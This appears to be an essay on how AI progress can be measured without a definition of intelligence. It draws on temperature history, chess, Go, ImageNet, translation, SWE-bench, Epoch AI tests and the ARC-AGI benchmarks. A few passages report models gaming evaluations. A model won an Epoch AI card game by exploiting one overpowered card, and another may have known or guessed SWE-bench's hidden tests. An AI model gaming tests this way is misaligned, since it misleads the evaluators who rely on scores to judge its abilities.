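Rescaling can remove an explosion. Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each 10% more capable than the one that built it. On the original scale, each machine improves on the last by a larger amount. If we take natural logarithms, every machine adds the same 0.095, so the growth is linear.

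Chalmers replies that the argument should use only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to actually mean that AI will far exceed the human level. He also suggests defining each step as a ratio, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Enough steps will then lead to superintelligence. But this assumes a ratio scale, and we have to choose which one by intuition. It may be safer to ask what the later machines could do, because the answer is the same on both scales.

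In a later reply to Chalmers about what an intelligence explosion could mean, Marcus Hutter separates faster thinking from better thinking. If a simulated society ran a thousand times faster, outsiders would see it do centuries of work in a few months, while the people inside would notice only that the outside world had almost stopped. So whether progress is "fast" depends on whose clock we use as well as on the scale. Hutter and Legg's formula for intelligence has a maximum score, so intelligence as they define it can't grow without limit, though a machine might approach the maximum very suddenly.

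People who build mathematical models of AI progress have to choose a measure. They typically write A for capability and assume that its growth rate depends on its current level. Ord points out that letting A stand for intelligence would be difficult even if researchers agreed on how to rank AI systems, because they would still have to decide what numbers to give them. Some modellers avoid the problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion in the supply of labour, not in intelligence.

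Ord also finds that singularities survive rescaling. A quantity has a singularity if it passes every finite level before some date, and if it does, so does its logarithm. So taking logarithms can't remove a singularity, though it can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Threshold dates survive rescaling for much the same reason, since a singularity is an endless series of thresholds that are all passed before one date.

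This works only if both measures can rise without limit. Engineers sometimes rate a system by the average time between its failures. If the system improves until it never fails, that average becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches only 100%. An infinite value on one measure of AI might likewise mean only that the system has mastered one kind of task.

### How people measured temperature before they could define it

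People used thermometers for about 250 years before they had a definition of temperature that didn't depend on a particular kind of thermometer. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, cover this history from the beginning.

The first standard for temperature was touch. Then came thermoscopes, which use the expansion of a fluid to show whether one thing is hotter than another, but not by how much. People trusted thermoscopes because their readings mostly matched touch, and then used them to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope shows that the water has a single temperature. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which people build a new standard on an old one and later use it to correct the old one.

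To put numbers on a thermoscope, people needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman kept his own standard. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood. Around 1727 John Fowler used the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. Even boiling water was unreliable. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then boiled at 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam instead, because its temperature was steadier.

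Fixed points didn't determine the size of the degrees between them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one can match at freezing and boiling but reach 50°C at different temperatures. According to NYU, De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. An equal mixture should read 40, halfway up his 80-degree scale, and his mercury thermometer read 38.6. But the test assumes that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted. The physicist Ernst Mach later concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until scientists choose one as the standard.

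William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a way to define temperature without choosing a fluid. In 1848 he defined degrees so that a unit of heat passing down one degree in an ideal engine does the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. In 1854 he defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat such an engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. This definition gives a ratio scale, with a true zero. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled. According to NYU, they could use these measurements to calculate how much an air thermometer differs from the absolute scale. The difference was never more than about 0.4 degrees between 0 and 300°C.

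Thomson's two scales also differ in the size of a degree. The 1848 scale is, in modern terms, the logarithm of the 1854 one. On an air thermometer, the intervals from 0 to 100 degrees and from 100 to 200 are equal, but on the 1848 scale the second is only about 80% as long as the first. An oven that heats up at a steady rate on the 1854 scale therefore heats up more and more slowly on the 1848 scale. This doesn't trouble physicists, because they know how both scales relate to heat and work and can convert between them.

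### Where the comparison with intelligence fails

In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), David Sherry argues that temperature is a better guide than abstract measurement theory to whether mental attributes are quantities. He credits Joseph Black's work of around 1760 with making it possible to tell a thermometer from a thermoscope. If Sherry is right, psychologists might one day establish that intelligence is a quantity, as Black and Thomson did for heat.

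But the makers of thermometers had advantages that AI researchers lack. Their thermometers differed on how much hotter one bath was than another, but almost always ranked the baths in the same order. Tests of AI often rank systems differently, and if Bundy and others are right that intelligence has many dimensions, there may be no single order for researchers to refine into a scale. Calibrating a thermometer with boiling water also doesn't change how water boils, whereas companies can train their models on tasks like those in a benchmark.

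Thomson also had a good theory of heat, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. A bad theory would be little help. Before thermodynamics, scientists who thought of heat as a fluid tried to calculate absolute zero, which is about −273°C, from measurements of melting and mixing. William Irvine got −900°F (about −518°C), and figures from Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace ranged from −600°C to −14,000°C.

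Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, but people in 1700 couldn't know that it would, and people who study intelligence don't know now whether intelligence is one. Still, the history of temperature shows that measurement can be useful long before anyone has a definition. A gardener in 1750 could tell from a falling thermometer that frost was coming, a century before Thomson defined temperature.

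### Hours, money and dates

AI researchers who want more than an ordinal scale usually borrow one from outside the field, often human working time. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Hours are on a ratio scale, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, but it doesn't follow that the model is twice as intelligent. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

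The price of having AI do a particular job can also be measured without agreeing on what intelligence is. If it falls from $100 to $10, it has fallen tenfold. But the price depends partly on what chips and electricity cost and on how much profit the seller takes, so it can fall without the model getting any better.

Dates require the fewest assumptions about scale. The day a model first passes a given test is the same whether people measure ability in percentage points, in log-odds or not at all, though they still have to agree on the test.

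## The historical record on particular tasks

Chess players agreed on a test of skill, winning games, long before there were computers. Elo ratings record how quickly chess programs improved. Go, image recognition, translation and programming have their own measures. Machines improved at these tasks at very different speeds, all without researchers agreeing on what intelligence is.

### Chess

The first complete chess program, from about 1957, played roughly as well as a human beginner, with a rating of around 800. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. One match doesn't settle who is stronger, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, counts chess programs as superhuman only from 2006. That year Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902, compared with 2851 for Kasparov and 2882 for the highest-rated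 human ever. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, and Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the best programs now above 3600.

That is about 43 points a year up to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The early ratings are rough, and programs earn theirs mostly by playing each other, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable. But there is no sign that improvement sped up or slowed down as programs passed the best humans.

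Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a similar rate of about 50 points a year over four decades and estimated that roughly half of it came from faster hardware and the rest from better software. On the same hardware, for example, Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one noticeable jump between 1984 and 2018. It put the 2008 ratings four years ahead of the trend, partly because the Swedish association that keeps the ratings had moved its tests to faster computers.

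Progress in chess was also easy to forecast, at least in hindsight. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had gained about forty rating points a year since 1960. Anyone who extended that trend from a rating of 800 in 1957 would have expected a program to pass Kasparov's 2851 in about 2008, two years after one did.

### Go

Go players measure a difference in strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though not smoothly. In one series of matches against strong teenagers, the handicap the best program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year. During another three-year stretch, it didn't fall at all.

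Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016 and the top-ranked player in May 2017. AI Impacts reports that a new version in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version from May. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months. Chess programs took more than seven years to gain as much. A program's record against its own predecessor may exaggerate its progress against other opponents, but this was still very fast.

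Experts quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) credited AlphaGo's success to its combination of search with deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from examples. DeepMind also used far more hardware than anyone before it. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its October 2015 match. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000.

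Opinions differ on how surprising this was. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes Go programs, extended the trend and expected superhuman play in about four years, which was nearly right. Many other people expected it to take much longer, although they and Yamashita agreed on what winning at Go meant.

### Image recognition

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, teams competed every year to write a program that could sort its photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. A program made an error if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won with a neural network called AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4%, nearly ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. The winning error rates in the next three years were 11.7%,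 6.7% and 3.6%. A person who had practised on the categories got about 5% wrong. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one.

AlexNet made the largest gain in percentage points. It removed 36% of the previous winner's errors, while the winners of 2014 and 2015 removed 43% and 46% of their predecessors' errors. The 2011 winner had removed only 9%, so progress sped up sharply on either measure.

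Grace's report came out in December 2013, a year after AlexNet. It found that gains in accuracy across machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had been shrinking steeply for decades, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. AI Impacts later added a note that machine learning had made much more progress by 2017. Grace had well-defined tasks and long records of scores, but little in them pointed to that progress. Researchers had found a method that worked much better than the old ones, and no definition would have let them predict when they would find it.

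### Translation and the funding collapses

In January 1954, researchers from IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate about sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Some of them expected to solve machine translation within five years. In 1966 the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". American agencies then stopped most of their funding for the research.

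ALPAC judged progress in machine translation to be slow and unpredictable, even though it had a definition of the task. It defined machine translation as a machine turning a text into useful text in another language without a human translating or editing it, and it had readers rate how clear and faithful the results were. Machine translation failed by this standard. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had described one reason in 1960. To translate "the box was in the pen", a machine has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and no program had that kind of knowledge.

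Translation improved again when researchers changed their methods. Around 1990 a group at IBM stopped writing rules and had a computer learn how words are usually translated by comparing the English and French versions of the Canadian parliament's proceedings. In 2016 Google replaced systems of that type with neural networks, and its researchers reported about 60% fewer errors on simple sentences. Grace, writing between these changes, saw accuracy rising more slowly in percentage points, but added that a point gained at around 90% accuracy arguably adds much more to a translation's usefulness than a point gained at 30%.

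AI as a whole lost much of its funding twice, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's science funders that AI programs worked on toy problems and failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search multiplied with every step. Britain then cut most of its support. In the US, Congress had told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a military use, and the department's research agency was disappointed by a large speech-understanding project.

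The second collapse began in 1987. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. These systems were expensive to update and failed on cases that no rule covered. Many ran on special computers that lost their market when ordinary workstations became cheaper and just as fast.

### A constant gap and a changing speed

Researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence in 1973, 1987, 2012 or 2016. As with self-driving cars, the lack of a definition can't explain why progress was slow in some years and fast in others, because it was constant throughout. Historians and researchers attribute the differences to things that changed, such as computing power, the amount of data, methods and funding.

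AlexNet's basic design was old. Researchers had trained smaller networks of the same type to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. By 2012 they had over a million labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train a network on them in about a week. They were no closer to agreeing on what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter had published their formula for intelligence in 2007, but AlexNet didn't use it.

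The lack of an agreed definition can't explain why AI progress was slow at some times and fast at others, because the definition was missing throughout. But it may have held AI back by some constant amount, and the historical record can't rule that out.

Chess may be the best evidence that the lack of an agreed definition held AI back. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, producing some science but mostly very fast flies. But he was mainly complaining about the influence of competitions and money, and an agreed definition wouldn't have removed either.

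### Jumps on well-defined measures

Deep learning surprised many people, so a sceptic who gave up the claim about speed could still argue that AI is unpredictable. But surprises like that also happen where everyone agrees on the definitions.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technology trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. Ten events each equaled more than a century of progress. For example, explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over about a thousand years, and then in 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

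Another of the ten jumps was in temperature, which has had an exact definition since 1854. A superconductor is a material that conducts electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911. It had to be below 4.2 kelvin, and over the next 75 years they slowly found others that worked at up to about 30 kelvin. They thought their best theory ruled out anything much warmer. Then in 1987 they found one that worked at over 90 kelvin, which surprised them even though they had an exact definition of temperature, accurate thermometers and a theory that had won a Nobel Prize.

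Other jumps could have been predicted. In 1957 the intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Planes had been getting faster gradually, but rockets had been improving more quickly. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets as well as planes could have seen the jump coming.

Only two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and ImageNet, were about AI, and Grace found no large jump in either. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was very short. Two trends are too few to show that AI improves smoothly. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the group started by searching for likely examples of jumps, so we can't take the other 36 trends as typical of technology.

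Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them one of these changes coincided with a jump. If this pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress. ImageNet fits the pattern, since errors kept falling quickly for years after AlexNet.

### A coding benchmark from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) collected 2,294 problems reported in open-source software. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers check the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of these, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and Vals AI stopped running the benchmark because it was saturated. The original set is somewhat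 harder, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large for that to explain it.

OpenAI had given up on the benchmark in February. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were to blame, OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. The models had also seen some of the answers in training. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 could reproduce the original programmers' exact repair.

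This makes the later scores hard to interpret. The faulty problems make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, about a sixth. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems in total, so it must have passed at least 67 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible even for the best programmer. Either the reviewers were too strict, or the model knew or guessed what the hidden tests required. The benchmark may have made progress look too slow in early 2026 and too fast by September.

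OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

These percentages are not exact measures of programming ability. But OpenAI's engineers found the faults by reading the problems and the tests, which didn't require a definition of intelligence. Having a definition wouldn't have fixed the tests either.

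### Are the measurable tasks the easy ones?

All these tasks have clear scores, and machines may be unusually good at such tasks. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, especially when people use the measures to guide their work. For example, it is easier to measure how well a program transcribes speech in a quiet room than how many everyday situations it can cope with.

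People can also make progress look fast by choosing examples afterwards. Grace found that programs for solving Boolean satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, improved by 5–15% a year in regular competitions. But one researcher had collected puzzles to show how much the programs had improved, and one of these took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds two years later. Even that collection included a puzzle that no program could finish within 3,000 seconds in 1994 or 2001.

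Everyday work is harder to score than a chess game. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research organisation tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest available.

Epoch AI has also tested whether models learn from experience, which matters a great deal if, as Chollet holds, intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), several models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game, up to thirty times. They could keep notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. An experienced human had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The models achieved far fewer and did no better at the end than at the beginning. Even with a guide containing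 all the advice an experienced player could think of, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

This was good evidence for the sceptics, because scores on other benchmarks were rising quickly at the time. The results were quite different by October. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's developers, reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch AI then banned the card. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed the same test, and occasionally match the best of them.

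To measure how much a model learns from practice, Epoch AI compares how well it does after many games with how well it does when it gets only two, since a model with a high score may just have started out better. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The models now learn from playing, though still modestly. An outside auditor thought the test might understate how well they can learn. But companies may have trained their newer models on similar games, in which case part of the improvement in the scores wouldn't carry over to an unfamiliar job.

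Whatever the reason, a weakness that seemed established in July had shrunk a lot within about three months. That should make us cautious about lists of things AI can't do, although the next weakness may not shrink as quickly.

### The AI effect

People stopped regarding chess and other skills as pinnacles of intellect once machines had mastered them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that whenever machines master something that seemed uniquely human, we decide that it was only mechanical. Researchers call this the AI effect. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the news got little attention, although the test had been the best-known standard for machine intelligence for 75 years.

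The AI effect can hide any amount of progress. Suppose that in 1990 someone lists ten abilities that take real intelligence. Every five years machines master two of them, and this person crosses those two off as mechanical and adds two harder ones. By 2015 machines have mastered everything on the original list, but the current list still has ten abilities that machines lack, so AI seems to have made no progress.

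The lack of an agreed definition does cause trouble here, because it lets people change the list without noticing. This can make them think progress is slow without slowing it.

Changing the list of tasks thought to require intelligence is sometimes reasonable. Before Deep Blue, people could sensibly believe that a machine would need a broad humanlike mind to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue showed that this was false by winning with a search of about 200 million positions a second. That is a good reason to think chess shows less about intelligence than people had thought, but it isn't a reason to change our minds about how quickly chess programs improved.

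Benchmark designers change their lists too, because benchmarks saturate or turn out to have faults. When OpenAI replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, the models' scores were much lower, although they hadn't got any worse at programming. Epoch AI's ban on the card could also look like moving the goalposts, especially since the best human player had used it as well. Epoch AI says it wanted to test learning in general rather than whether a model could find one trick. It has disclosed the change and plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed as well.

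## Tests built from definitions of intelligence

Whether Epoch AI was right to ban the card depends on what its test was supposed to measure. Some researchers have tried to settle such questions beforehand by defining intelligence and then building a test from the definition. If other benchmarks make progress look faster than it is because nobody has defined what they measure, these tests should show slower progress.

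### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives an exact form to an idea that many informal definitions share, that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one head works best with fair coins. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

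The formula combines the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
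- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this preference. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

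Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which action has led to the best reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes into account every environment it might be in, would get the highest possible score. Nobody knows how well a person would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in information from human senses.

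Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment. To be sure we had found it, we would have to try all the shorter programs, but some of those never finish running, and no general method can tell us which. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by trying it in many randomly generated environments. They don't think a definition also has to be a practical test. Mathematicians, for example, have an exact definition of a random sequence, but no test can confirm that a sequence meets it.

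Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They believed that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. This is close to the sceptic's second premise, and it comes from one of the people who wrote the formula. But Legg and Veness offered it as a reason to work on definitions and didn't conclude that progress was slow.

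### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which in the formula is set by the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

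An unlucky choice of machine can make the difference enormous. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the measure "entirely subjective". They describe an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets the maximum reward forever or nothing forever, and they show that this environment alone can have 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. They also prove that AIXI scores close to zero on some machines, and that an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score on others.

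These machines are contrived, because they depend on a language in which a very odd environment takes almost no code to describe. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural.

Others object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for choosing them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have more than 100 bits of complexity, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few with less.

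Running a company means dealing with customers, employees and markets, and a program that described all of them would be very long. If it were 1,000 bits longer than the description of a simple game, playing the game would count 2^1000 times as much as running the company. A machine could learn to run companies and barely improve its score, so progress could be slow by this definition while machines took over much of the economy.

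A sceptic who asks for an exact definition can therefore have one and still not know how fast AI is improving.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Legg and Hutter leave computing power out of their definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But their formula does favour agents that learn quickly, since slow learners miss rewards.

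Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficient learning. The definition, as quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what a system knows before it starts, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how much the new tasks differ from what it has already seen. By this definition, someone who becomes good at chess after ten games is more intelligent than someone who needs a thousand, other things being equal.

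Chollet designed ARC, later called ARC-AGI-1, to hold priors and experience fixed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule and assumes only basic ideas that all people share, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

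The best language models' scores on ARC-AGI rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, as Chollet recalled in a statement that Willison (2024) quotes. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this surprising and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, and the version it later released did worse. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 65.7%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

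ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, launched a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle without training. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%. GPT-5 scored 9.9% that August, at $0.73 per puzzle. ARC Prize's results table shows that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% by November 2026. It cost $0.50 per puzzle, according to figures quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

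The cost per puzzle matters because a system could reach a high score inefficiently, by trying a huge number of answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar scores differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose almost tenfold while the cost per puzzle fell.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on 25 March 2026, is closer to Chollet's definition. It consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends both on solving levels and on how many actions the player takes compared with people, because each action gives the player more experience of the game.

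Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it loses its reasoning after each action, except for any notes it chooses to write. The adapted one keeps that reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh on every turn and gradually lost the record of its oldest moves. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

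Much of the gap therefore comes from forgetting rather than from an inability to work out the rules. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none. It scored 34 points less in the standard setup at maximum effort. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notebook would probably struggle too.

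ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that using the same standard setup for every company's models makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, since the setup provides all the information they require. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead favours testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but concedes that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes people more intelligent.

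Chollet's definition doesn't settle this disagreement, because he defines intelligence as a property of a learning system, and people can still disagree about whether the memory setup is part of that system. Whether they count it also affects how fast progress seems. TNW admits that its early coverage, like that of many others, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard setup alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, which is less dramatic but still very fast.

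The 70.3% score is also hard to compare with human performance. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. If that estimate is right and applies to the games used for scoring, GPT-6.2 Astra does better than the average tester even in the standard setup.

Having a definition didn't make these results easier to predict. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models would still need many more actions than people even when they solved the games. But in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Chollet, who wrote the definition, also underestimated the pace of progress, as he had with o3. He guessed that a frontier model would take about a year to saturate the test, depending on how much companies targeted it. Six months later, in a post quoted in intenex's forum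 thread, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast.

### What a high ARC score leaves open

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived. It repeated this in September, when Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president were saying that AGI was already here. The test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Recht's complaint that ARC is too specific to test general intelligence also applies to ARC-AGI-3.

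Another doubt is that the test counts what a model does during a game, but not what it learned in training. Someone who had practised thousands of similar games would need fewer moves than a beginner, and we wouldn't attribute all of the difference to intelligence. ARC Prize reports top scores only on puzzles it keeps private, so models can't simply memorise the answers. But companies can still train models on puzzles of the same kind, as OpenAI did with o3.

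Models can also get the right answer without fully grasping the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and asked five models to use each rule in other ways. The models had to do these five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new examples follow it
- invent an example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

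GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the original puzzles, and two Chinese models solved fewer. The share of puzzles on which a model also passed all five new tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower. On 50 puzzles the researchers wrote, the models passed all five tasks 1–8% of the time.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on the five tasks. They mostly ran the models with little reasoning effort, and stronger models have since come out. Their most telling finding is that models often stated the rule correctly and then contradicted it. A person who did that would seem not to have understood the rule, but it is less clear what it means in a machine.

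### Ten abilities in one score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. To make this testable, they choose ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from the results of many mental tests. The ten include reasoning and several kinds of memory and perception, and they adapt human tests to measure each one. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, so an AI that matched a well-educated adult on all ten would score 100%.

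Scores rose from 27% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 57% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a gain of about 12 points a year. Hendrycks and colleagues take the scores as evidence of both rapid progress and a substantial remaining gap. GPT-5 did well on abilities that depend on knowledge and badly on others, especially storing long-term memories. Their site gives scores for only these two models, so it doesn't show what has happened since.

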